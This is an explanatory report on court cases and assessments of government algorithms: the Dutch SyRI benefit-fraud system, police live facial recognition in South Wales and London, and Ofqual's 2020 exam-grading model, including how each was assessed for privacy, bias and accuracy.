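The government did not publish the risk model or all of its indicators, and it did not disclose which data it had used in a particular project. It argued that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. While the law was going through parliament, officials gave a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as a bank balance that grew enormously within a year, or two benefit recipients who lived together but were registered at different addresses. In court the government added more examples, but did not explain what verifiable information they were based on.

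The judges did not see the model either. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a form of machine learning. The government called it a simple decision tree that compared facts already on file. The court said it could not assess whether the government's description was correct. Based on what ministers had told parliament, it accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but it noted that the legislation allowed for both.

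People whose records went into SyRI had little chance of finding out. The ministry announced each project in the Government Gazette, and municipalities could send residents a letter, as happened in one Rotterdam project. But no law required anyone to notify people individually. The ministry kept a register of risk reports for two years, and people could ask whether they were in it, though few would have had a reason to.

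This made it difficult for an individual to sue. The court declared two writers' claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete connection between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The case could proceed because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the people or the general interest they represent. Four organisations had valid claims: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, and an association of independent psychotherapy practices. The trade union federation FNV joined on their side.

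### Early warnings about the bill

Mirjam Sabir led the ministry's work on the legislation from 2011 to 2014. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023) is a transcript of her later sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. She said that municipalities had asked for more power to link records because they had too few staff to check every benefit by hand. Asked whether anyone had debated the need for a new law, she answered that the need "was certain from the start".

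There was little evidence that linking records worked. In June 2012 a government inspectorate reported that linking had helped uncover some fraud, but that municipalities gave too little feedback to judge how effective it was. The ministry did no further research and relied on figures from earlier projects, which included estimated proceeds of €58 million over 2010 to 2012. It also added to the bill a duty to report results. Sabir did not know how much money the projects had actually brought in.

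The same month, the data protection authority advised the ministry not to submit the bill as it stood. It thought the ministry had not shown a pressing social need for such a serious intrusion or properly justified combining so many data sets. It also could not tell which methods and indicators would determine whose records were linked. Sabir said that she and her colleagues were surprised, because they had had a friendly meeting with the authority and believed they had explained themselves well. They expanded the explanatory memorandum but changed little in the bill itself.

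The authority wanted the legislation to specify exactly which data agencies could share. Sabir objected, reasonably, because she feared that officials would tick items off a long list instead of asking what each project needed. The decree included a list anyway, but its categories were so broad that it hardly restricted anyone.

The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, also warned that officials might use people's data for other purposes, and that a person with two characteristics statistically linked to fraud could still be unlikely to have committed any. If 2% of households in an area receive money they are not entitled to, and a pair of characteristics makes this five times as likely, then nine of every ten households with both characteristics are still honest. Inspectors who visit those households will find five times as many cases as they would by visiting households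 at random, so the model is useful to the agency even though most of the people it flags are innocent.

The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit, broadly supported the bill but warned about false positives. The ministry responded by requiring agencies to investigate every risk report before acting on it. That would protect people from an automatic fine, but not from an unjustified investigation.

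The Council also objected that the minister would have to approve any request that met the formal conditions, even if he expected it to produce little of use. It advised giving him discretion to refuse. The ministry declined because its lawyers thought such discretion would let him refuse without giving reasons. It accepted the Council's advice to narrow the law's purpose by removing a reference to "other abuses".

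Members of parliament could read these objections because the Council's advice was printed as a parliamentary paper, together with the minister's reply (Raad van State, 2013). Parliament nevertheless passed the bill in 2013 without debate and, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2019), without a vote. Dutch lawmakers had access to much of the criticism, whereas Australian officials had kept the damaging advice from the ministers who approved Robodebt.

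### The decree of 2014

The decree gave the government a second chance to address the criticism. The Council of State delivered its advice on 15 May 2014, and the Staatscourant published it with the minister's reply as *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014). The Council said it could hardly think of any personal data that the 17 categories would exclude. The list seemed designed to give officials as much room as possible rather than to limit them. In the Council's view, the government still had a duty to set clear limits in the decree, even if the choice of data was left to each project.

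The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, kept the categories broad, replying that projects could have different themes and that it was undesirable to rule out data in advance. However, he moved some definitions from the explanatory notes into the decree, and specified that health insurance data meant only whether a person had insurance. The Council had also pointed out that "detention data" were criminal records, which the government had told parliament SyRI would not use. Asscher renamed the category "grounds for exclusion from benefits" and said that agencies needed to know only that someone was in prison, not why.

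The Council suggested telling people about a risk report once the investigation was over, because those it cleared might otherwise never learn of the report. Asscher refused, saying this would take disproportionate effort and reveal how investigators worked.

Sabir's questioners in parliament said that the data protection authority had repeated much of its earlier criticism in 2014, and she did not dispute this. That October, Asscher listed the changes he had made on the authority's advice in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2014). The register would now keep risk reports for two years, and the inspectorate would have to destroy, within a month, any data that did not lead to a report. These changes improved what happened to the data afterwards, but the government largely ignored the more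 fundamental criticism about how much data SyRI could collect and how little anyone could know about its methods. It planned to evaluate the system in 2020, and the court stopped the system that year.

### One assessment for the whole law

The government assessed the effect on privacy while preparing the decree, and the explanatory notes to the draft included a section on this assessment. The Council of State found that the section contradicted the rest of the notes, which said in three places that the decree did not concern sensitive data, because the section said that SyRI would process such data. Asscher agreed to correct the inconsistency.

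For individual projects, the ministry relied on each participating agency to check that its own data were necessary, that the harm to people was proportionate and that no less intrusive method was available. Sabir compared this to what people would now call a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). But no agency had to consider the effect of all the data together, even though combining the data caused most of the intrusion.

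The ministry paid even less attention to discrimination. When the inquiry asked Sabir what had prevented the use of potentially discriminatory indicators, she answered that agencies could not share sensitive data such as a person's ethnicity. But other data can act as a proxy for ethnicity. One permitted category showed whether a person had to attend a civic integration programme, a requirement aimed at immigrants. The risk models remained secret, so it is unknown whether any of them used this category.

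An advisory group called the Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams (LSI) examined requests to use SyRI before the minister decided on them. Its members represented the ministry, the tax authority, the inspectorate, municipalities and other bodies with an interest in catching fraud. An agency that made a request could therefore sit on the group that advised the minister about it.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

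The court examined the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It had to decide whether fighting fraud justified the intrusion, and it used the GDPR's data protection principles to interpret that test.

The court agreed that there was a pressing social need to act against welfare fraud. Fraud undermines the public support that social security depends on, and the government had cited undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in fraud involving other benefits. The court also thought the government should be free to use new technology for this purpose.

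The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had failed to produce results. The court replied that the government could show a pressing social need without establishing beforehand that SyRI was effective. This was a significant concession to the state, because it meant that the lack of good evidence in 2012 was not in itself a reason to strike down the law.

The court found that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The law did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate made its final selection. Without this information, people could hardly contest a risk report, and those who were never the subject of one could not check that the government had used their data properly.

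Secrecy also prevented the court from ruling out discrimination. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants said that searching these districts more closely would uncover more irregularities there and reinforce their bad reputation, whether or not fraud was more common. The court did not consider this use of SyRI unlawful in every case, but it saw a risk that the system would unintentionally make connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Without access to the indicators and the model, no one could verify that the safeguards were enough to counter that risk. The inspectorate's analysts checked for errors, but their method was also secret, and the data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and after the fact.

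The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process, so it considered a proper review before each project essential. The law left this review to the participating agencies, each of which looked only at its own files. The court rejected the government's argument that these separate reviews added up to a comprehensive one. The law did not require an independent body to weigh the combined files against the purpose of the project.

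The LSI did not fill this gap. Its advice was not binding and had no explicit basis in the law, and its members came from organisations that wanted to catch fraud. The inspectorate sat on the LSI, could take part in a project and also decided which hits became risk reports. The government had not explained how these roles were kept separate.

The government also argued that it did not need a DPIA for every project because it had carried one out for the legislation. The GDPR allows this in principle when a law regulates the processing and lawmakers have already assessed its impact. But this assessment predated the GDPR, and the court did not have enough information to tell whether it met the regulation's standards. The government also had not explained why it could not assess each project separately, given how intrusive the projects were. As far as the court knew, there had been only five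 since the legislation took effect.

For these reasons the court did not accept the defence, but it stopped short of finding that the government had breached the GDPR's rules on DPIAs. Having found a violation of Article 8, it saw no need to decide on any specific provision of the GDPR. (The British Court of Appeal went further later that year and found a police force's assessment legally deficient.)

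The court also left open whether SyRI fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. But it did not decide whether producing a report counted as an automated decision, or whether an exception applied. The ruling is therefore not a precedent for treating a risk report as an automated decision under the GDPR.

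The court judged the legislation, not the treatment of individuals, and did not find that SyRI had harmed any particular person or that its model was biased. The claimants could therefore win without the evidence the government was withholding, but the public learned almost nothing about how accurate SyRI had been.

### What the claimants won

The court declared that Section 65 of the law and the accompanying chapter of the decree, which together authorised SyRI, were not binding on the four organisations and the people they represented. It left in place Section 64, which allowed public bodies to exchange data to fight fraud, with or without SyRI.

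The court refused the claimants' request for the risk models used in two projects, because they could seek disclosure through the administrative courts and because the illegality of the legislation did not in itself oblige the government to hand over the models. The claimants had also asked the government to destroy all the personal data it had collected for SyRI. The court considered this request too general, and too dependent on individual circumstances to decide in a collective case. It ordered the government to pay the claimants €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for their lawyers.

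Neither the judgment nor the ministry's figures show whether SyRI was good at finding fraud. To judge the model, one would need to know how many of the people named in risk reports had broken the rules, and how many cases inspectors would have found by checking the same number of households chosen at random. The €58 million that the ministry cited while preparing the law does not measure this, because it was an estimate and covered joint anti-fraud projects, most of which did not use SyRI.

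### Similar projects after the ruling

The neighbourhood investigations continued. In 2022 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos found that agencies working through the LSI had selected dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for data-driven profiling. Lighthouse Reports' *Mass profiling system SyRI resurfaces in the Netherlands despite ban* reports that the journalists' investigation began with a request to the city of Utrecht for documents. The city was working with national agencies to predict welfare fraud with an algorithm in Overvecht, one of its poorer districts, but not citywide.

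The documents listed risk indicators such as having a partner abroad or being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Agencies also analysed data on water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. In Zaandam they targeted one apartment building, where a mother of three said inspectors had searched through her family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

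Legal experts who saw the documents, including members of the coalition that had sued, concluded that the government was still using a slightly altered version of SyRI. The comparison was reasonable, since the same group of agencies was combining similar data about similar neighbourhoods. But the court had disapplied only the provisions on SyRI, leaving the general power to exchange data intact, and no court has ruled on whether the later projects were lawful.

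Carola Schouten, then the minister for poverty policy, participation and pensions, responded by announcing an external review of the LSI's methods. In November 2023 the government said it would halt all neighbourhood projects for detecting benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024). The news site Follow the Money called the halt temporary in a headline. Reporters had meanwhile learned that data protection officers inside government had warned about such projects for years. One wrote that officials would find fraud in poor areas "because we have looked" there, and would take this as proof that poor areas had more of it.

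Some of the neighbourhood projects had used an algorithm from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a machine learning model that illegally treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. More than 20,000 parents suffered harm ranging from bankruptcy to trauma, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Administrative courts knew of the harsh consequences but ignored them, leaving the parents with little protection, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the final report of the parliamentary inquiry that had questioned Sabir.

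The inquiry also examined SyRI, the black box and the neighbourhood projects. It concluded that the government's use of data to fight benefit fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. The Hague court had faulted the SyRI legislation for containing too few safeguards. The inquiry found that officials across the wider system had also failed to apply the safeguards the law did contain.

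## Police facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 to look for wanted people in crowds. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

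Like SyRI, the software only flagged people, and officials decided what to do. Bridges could not point to any dramatic harm, since no officer had spoken to him. The force had completed written privacy and equality assessments, and the judges examined whether they were good enough. The Dutch court had left that question open for SyRI's DPIA. The ruling therefore deals more directly than the Australian and Dutch cases with what makes a pre-deployment assessment adequate.

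### From a passing face to a police stop

Before each deployment, officers put together a watchlist of photographs, mostly taken in police custody. The software turned each face into a set of measurements called a biometric template. Cameras on police vehicles or poles then filmed people walking past, and the software compared a template of each passer-by's face with those on the watchlist.

Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score passed a set threshold, the software alerted an officer, who compared the two images. If the officer thought they showed the same person, colleagues nearby might speak to that person. When there was no match, the system immediately deleted the facial image and its template, though the force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

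If the threshold is too low, the software flags many strangers, and if it is too high, the software misses people the police are looking for. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the user change it. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used to measure it.

The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces over the 50 deployments. One deployment was on 21 December 2017 in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff. Bridges said he walked within ten feet of the police van before he realised what it was being used for. The watchlists that day covered one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The software produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and police made two arrests.

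Results over a longer period were worse. Police constable Dominic Edgell reviewed deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018 and counted 290 alerts. Of these, 208 (72%) were wrong, and officers had to catch the mistakes by eye.

### What the two courts decided

Bridges relied on human rights, data protection and equality law, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2019). The table compares the court's September 2019 decision with the outcome of the appeal.

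| Issue | First ruling, 2019 | Appeal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Were there clear enough rules on using the system? | Yes | No |
| Were the two deployments Bridges complained of proportionate? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the DPIA adequate? | Yes | No |
| Did the force have a proper policy document for sensitive data? | Left undecided | Rightly left undecided |
| Did the force meet the public sector equality duty? | Yes | No |

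The policy document was a minor issue. Both deployments took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 required one, and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, thought the force's later version was barely sufficient. After the 2019 ruling, the Commissioner published guidance and the force revised the document.

### Who could be listed and where cameras could go

Article 8, the privacy right that also decided the SyRI case, allows interference only "in accordance with the law". A public body therefore needs published rules clear enough to prevent officials from acting arbitrarily. By the time of the appeal, the parties agreed that the police had the power to use facial recognition but disagreed about whether the rules sufficiently limited how officers used it.

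The first court thought that data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together gave the interference a sufficient basis in law. It also noted that the force was still running a trial and might improve its policies. The Court of Appeal found this reasoning "a little curious", because an interference either has a sufficient basis in law or it does not.

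The appeal judges searched the force's documents for limits on who could go on a watchlist. In an early privacy assessment, the force had listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police. The force left it out of the later DPIA, which therefore described narrower watchlists than the ones officers had been using, since those had included people of possible intelligence interest.

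The judges found no limits on where the force could place cameras. The force had written in the DPIA that it had used the system at all types of event, from large concerts and sports fixtures to indoor arenas. This described past use but did not set out what officers were allowed to do. For example, no rule required them to have reasonable grounds for thinking that someone on the watchlist would be present.

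These gaps gave individual officers too much discretion, so the interference with privacy was unlawful. The court declined to write new rules for the police, but it stressed that deleting unmatched faces immediately was crucial and hoped that future policies would require this instead of just describing it.

Although this settled the Article 8 claim, the court also considered whether the two deployments were proportionate, and agreed with the first court that they were. It found the effect on Bridges negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This makes it hard to challenge a practice that has a small effect on each of hundreds of thousands of people. The judges accepted that a court might weigh the effect on everyone if a claimant challenged a general policy, but Bridges had complained about the effect on himself.

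### Why the DPIA was unlawful

The first court had said it would find a breach of section 64, which sets the DPIA duty for police forces, if the force had approached its assessment on a "demonstrably false" footing or in a clearly inadequate way. But it thought the assessment was conscientious.

Bridges and the Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, argued that the force had paid too little attention to people who were not on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal thought some of this criticism unfair, because the force had recognised that Article 8 was relevant and had openly stated that it meant to process as many people as possible. But the force had wrongly concluded that its use of the system would comply with Article 8, when officers had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the system. It had therefore failed to assess the risks this discretion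 created or to plan measures to address them.

A public body can thus complete every part of a DPIA in good faith and still break the law if it starts from a mistaken view of people's rights. This is a demanding standard, but other organisations can learn little from the ruling about how much factual research they must do. The judges found the DPIA deficient as an "inevitable consequence" of their decision on the rules, and did not say that the force should have collected better evidence.

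The Information Commissioner had also complained that the DPIA did not address racial or gender bias, or the risk that officers would stop people whom the software had wrongly flagged. The court did not rule on these complaints because they fell outside the grounds of appeal. It dealt with bias under the equality duty instead. Bridges therefore does not establish that every DPIA on facial recognition must include a bias test.

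### The equality duty and the vendor's secret data

Developers train facial recognition software on many photographs. If some groups are poorly represented in those photographs, the software may make more mistakes about them, and police may then stop more innocent people from those groups.

The force completed an equality impact assessment in April 2017, shortly before the trial began. The force concluded that nothing needed further investigation and never did another assessment. Bridges argued that the force had failed to find out whether the software was biased, but he did not claim that it was.

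The first court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument because nobody had given the force a specific reason to suspect the software of bias in 2017, and there was still no firm evidence of bias two years later. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information, so the force could not rely on a lack of evidence when it had not looked for any.

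The force also had reasons to check the software's accuracy. Under the national surveillance camera code, in place since 2013, police facial recognition should be "suitably validated". The force's own operating procedure kept most children off watchlists because the software was less accurate on immature faces, so officials knew that accuracy could vary with the kind of person being scanned.

The force pointed out that nobody would be stopped unless two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act on an alert. The court found this insufficient because people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. In any case, the duty concerns what an authority finds out and considers, and a later check by an officer cannot replace that.

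Edgell's review of the alerts did not help the force either, because he did not know the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past. The system deleted the data of those it did not flag. Of the alerts it did produce, 98% of the correct ones and 98.5% of the false ones concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he had concluded from this that there was no sign of ethnic bias.

Without the missing information, Edgell's figures are consistent with bias in either direction. Suppose that 100,000 people passed the cameras, and that the software wrongly flagged 205 white people and three people who were not white. If people who were not white made up 1% of the crowd, their false alert rate would be 0.3%, compared with about 0.2% for white people. If they made up 10%, their rate would be 0.03%, and the rate for white people would still be about 0.2%.

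His figures for men and women are also hard to interpret. About 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that they matched easily. The crowds may also have contained fewer women than men from the watchlist, which would mean fewer correct alerts for women and so a higher share of false ones.

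NEC, the Japanese company that developed the software, held the best evidence about the training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, testified that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. He would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, said that without those details neither he nor the police could tell whether the software was biased.

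The judges did not decide which of the two experts was right. They thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not relieve the force of its equality duty, which a public body cannot delegate to its supplier. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued. It had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free from unacceptable racial or sex bias.

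### What reasonable steps would have involved

The court said that a public body must take reasonable steps, with rigour and an open mind, to find out what it does not yet know, but it did not prescribe a test. Running a trial of the technology does not postpone this duty, and the judges thought it might be all the more important to gather the information before or during a trial.

The force could have asked an independent expert to inspect the training data in confidence, or made such access a condition of buying the software. It could also have tested the software's results without seeing the data. One way is to recruit volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, put some of them on a watchlist and have everyone walk past the cameras. The testers can then compare how often the software wrongly flags or misses members of each group. Because they know who took part, they have the totals that Edgell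 lacked.

Such a test has to be large. If the software wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and members of each group walk past the camera 1,000 times, the test would produce only about one false alert per group, too few for a comparison. The testers must also use the same threshold and watchlist size that officers will use on the street, since both affect the number of errors.

A public body does not automatically breach this duty if it runs a good test and finds some bias. It may decide how much weight to give the effects once it has properly considered them, but separate laws against discrimination still apply.

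Bridges had asked for damages, but by the end of the appeal both sides agreed that a declaration was enough. Using wording the police had proposed, the court declared that the force had breached Article 8, section 64 and the equality duty. It did not ban the technology, order a bias test or find that the software was biased.

### The London ruling of 2026

London's Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition in 2016 and made it routine in January 2020. On 23 February 2024 the software mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers near London Bridge doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The kind of human check that South Wales Police had relied on did not prevent this.

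Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The police replaced their policy in September 2024. Thompson and Carlo then withdrew their challenge to the old policy under a consent order that included a payment to Thompson. As a result, no judge ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him. They continued the case against the new policy.

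On 21 April 2026, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The Metropolitan Police had filled the gaps identified in *Bridges*. They could now use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggested a wanted person would be present. The policy specified who could go on the watchlist in each situation, and a senior officer had to decide whether each deployment was proportionate.

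The claimants said these limits still left police free to choose almost any busy part of London. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police district. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 62% of London, counting only roads and paths. The police calculated that the usable parts of hotspots covered 7.6% of London. The judges thought Utley's figures did not help, because a policy can cover a large area and still have clear rules. They refused to admit his reports.

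In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that the claimants' narrow challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy left significant questions unanswered. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they also brought no claim under the equality duty, and the judges were not persuaded by the limited arguments they heard about discrimination. The ruling therefore does not establish that the Metropolitan Police had tested their software adequately. In Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, the barrister Hannah Slarks notes that the force had the advantage of knowing what had troubled the judges in *Bridges*, and she expects discrimination to feature in future cases.

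London's system also operates on a larger scale than the one in South Wales. In the eight months from September 2024, police carried out 130 deployments and scanned about 1.7 million faces. Their watchlists averaged 15,537 people, while the South Wales system could hold at most 2,000. With a longer watchlist, the software compares each passer-by with more photographs, so a false match is more likely unless the police raise the match threshold or use more accurate software.

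The judges declined to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, such as those recently installed in Croydon, south London, because that would be speculation. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. It also reports that police planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the force announced that 100 officers were testing handheld facial recognition on London's streets, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes the technology.

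## England's 2020 exam grading algorithm

No court ruled on the algorithm that graded England's pupils in 2020. Students and campaign groups threatened claims for judicial review, but the government withdrew the grades on 17 August, four days after A-level results came out and before any claim reached a hearing. However, the exam regulator, Ofqual, published an unusually full account of how it designed and tested the algorithm, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

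Ofqual looked for unequal effects on protected groups before it used its grading algorithm, whereas South Wales Police had never checked its facial recognition software for bias. Ofqual also compared rival models on real exam results and measured their errors. The public still rejected the grades within days, so this case shows what a serious pre-deployment assessment can miss.

### Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades

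English pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities make most of their offers conditional on A-level grades. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and, as far as possible, keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years'.

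For each pupil in each subject, schools sent the exam boards a grade and a rank. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, describe the grade as the school's best judgement of what the pupil would have achieved if exams had gone ahead. The rank was the pupil's place among everyone taking the subject at that school.

The teachers' A-level grades were much higher than usual. They put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and 13.9% at A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each of those predictions may have been reasonable, but every year some pupils have a bad day, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

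Ofqual also worried about fairness between schools. If it accepted the teachers' grades, pupils with cautious teachers would lose out to pupils with generous ones. It trusted the teachers' rankings more because research suggests people are better at comparing two pupils than at judging one against an abstract standard.

### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual designed the model and the exam boards ran it. For each subject at each school or college, the boards:

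1. worked out what share of the school's pupils had achieved each grade over the previous three years (one or two years for GCSEs);
2. adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors;
3. handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking;
4. moved the grade boundaries nationally so that overall results in the subject came close to a national prediction.

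The second step used this formula:

P(k) = c(k) + r × [q(k) − p(k)]

For one subject at one school:

- k is a grade, such as A;
- P(k) is the predicted share of this year's pupils at grade k or higher;
- c(k) is the share of the school's past pupils who achieved grade k or higher;
- q(k) is the share of this year's pupils who would reach grade k if they progressed from their earlier exams at the national rate;
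- p(k) is the same expected share for the school's past pupils;
- r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results the boards could find, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

For A levels, the earlier results were pupils' average GCSE scores. If the boards could find none, r was zero and the school's past results carried over unchanged.

An invented example shows how this could affect a strong pupil. A school has entered 60 pupils for A-level biology in three years, and none has achieved an A*. This year's class of 20 is like the earlier ones, except that one outstanding pupil has replaced a pupil with almost no chance of an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally. In the data Ofqual used to illustrate its method, 36.1% of pupils in that band achieved an A*.

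She therefore raises the expected share of A*s in her class by 0.361 ÷ 20, or about 0.018. If the boards have earlier results for everyone, r is 1, and:

P(A*) = 0 + 1 × 0.018 = 0.018

For a class of 20, that comes to 0.36 of an A*. The model gave the top-ranked pupil an A* only if the class was due at least half of one, so she could get one only if the national adjustment in the last step lowered the boundary. Her teachers ranked her first and gave her an A*, but for a class of this size the model used only their ranking. If the class had two such pupils, it would be due 0.72 of an A*, and one of them would get the grade.

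The same arithmetic could fail the lowest-ranked pupil. In Ofqual's worked example, a few of a school's past pupils had been ungraded, so the model left the last of the 35 pupils in 2020 ungraded too. With exams cancelled, teachers across England had graded 99.7% of A-level entries E or above, which is a pass. The calculated grades reduced this to 98.2%, a net increase of roughly 11,000 failed entries.

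Pupils at improving schools got no credit for their school's progress. Ofqual considered projecting trends forward but had good reason not to, because it found that few schools had a steady trend. Only 0.8% had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016.

### The exemption for small classes

A school's record is a poor guide if only a handful of pupils have taken the subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of two numbers, n, the pupils entered this year, and m, those entered over the past years in the data:

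H = 2 ÷ (1/n + 1/m)

This average stays low if either number is low. Pupils received their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the boards blended the two. A school with eight pupils in 2020 and 24 in earlier years would have an H of 12, and its teachers' grades would count for 30% of the predicted distribution.

Ofqual expected the use of teachers' grades for small classes to push results up, since those grades were likely to be generous. In a simulation on 2019 data, it added 0.89 percentage points to the share of A-level entries at A or above. Ofqual could have offset the increase by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them. This spared those pupils an extra reduction, but they still had to compete for university places against applicants who had kept their teachers' grades.

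### Testing the model on 2019 results

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 versions of the model in the spring of 2020. Because they had no 2020 exam results to check against, they used earlier years' data to predict 2019 grades and counted how often a pupil's predicted grade exactly matched the real one. They started with four A levels and four GCSEs. The method Ofqual chose was among the most accurate and compared well with the alternatives across different kinds of school, although predictions were generally less accurate where a school entered fewer pupils. It was also easier to run, as some alternatives failed because the software could not converge on a solution.

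Ofqual then tested the chosen version on more subjects. In 51 of 55 A levels, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result. The figure exceeded 90% in only 12 of 22 GCSEs, though it was at least 99% in English language, English literature and mathematics.

Being within one grade is a loose standard. In 2019, about 68% of A-level entries in England received an A, B or C, so giving every entry a B would have met the standard for all of those. Ofqual's model did far better than that, but an applicant can lose a university place over a single grade.

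The test also relied on information that the boards would not have in 2020. Ofqual ranked the 2019 pupils by their actual exam marks. The 2020 pupils had no marks, so their teachers had to rank them, while schools were closed to most pupils. In recent studies, the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades had ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, which is strong but well short of perfect, and studies up to 1997 had often found weaker correlations. The test therefore measured how accurate the grades would be if every teacher ranked every class correctly. In describing the method, Ofqual wrote that the only limitation of using real marks was that some pupils would tie, though in its summary of the results it acknowledged assuming that the rankings were correct.

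Other limitations of the tests made the model look less accurate than it was. For most GCSEs, Ofqual could test with only one year of past results, although the exam boards would often have two. It thought this understated accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The tests also left out the special treatment of small classes, where predictions were weakest.

Ofqual argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, since examiners often disagree about which grade a script deserves. The comparison is a useful reminder that normal exam grades are uncertain too. But examiners have at least read the pupil's work, and a pupil who suspects a mistake can normally ask for a review of the marking, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no scripts.

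### What the equality analysis could not detect

Before choosing the model, Ofqual examined whether the model's errors were linked to the mix of pupils in a school. It considered sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language, eligibility for free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation, in five GCSEs and three A levels. The links were weak. In GCSE English language, each extra percentage point of girls in a school's entry led the model to underestimate the share of pupils reaching grade 4 by 0.08 percentage points. Ofqual calculated that about 8% of schools had enough girls for the error to exceed one percentage point.

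This analysis used the predictions from the 2019 tests, so it did not cover the exemption for small classes.

On results day, Ofqual published a second analysis, which compared the gaps between groups of pupils in the 2020 grades with those in the two previous years. Among A-level entries from pupils eligible for free school meals, 18.0% received an A or above, compared with 18.1% in 2019. For other pupils, the figure rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap widened from 6.1 to 7.1 percentage points, but it had been 6.7 in 2018, so this was close to normal variation. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The analysis left out A-level mathematics, the most popular subject, because the course had changed too recently for a three-year comparison.

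Comparing gaps between social groups over time is a sensible way to check whether a new system has made existing inequalities worse. This model was almost certain to pass that check because it gave each school, and therefore each social group, roughly the same results as before. The comparison could not show whether the right pupils had received the grades.

Suppose two schools have the same mix of pupils. One has improved, and ten pupils the model gives a B would have earned an A in the exam. The other has declined, and ten pupils the model gives an A would have earned a B. The model gives all 20 pupils the wrong grade because it repeats each school's past results, yet the average grades by sex, income and ethnic group can still be exactly right.

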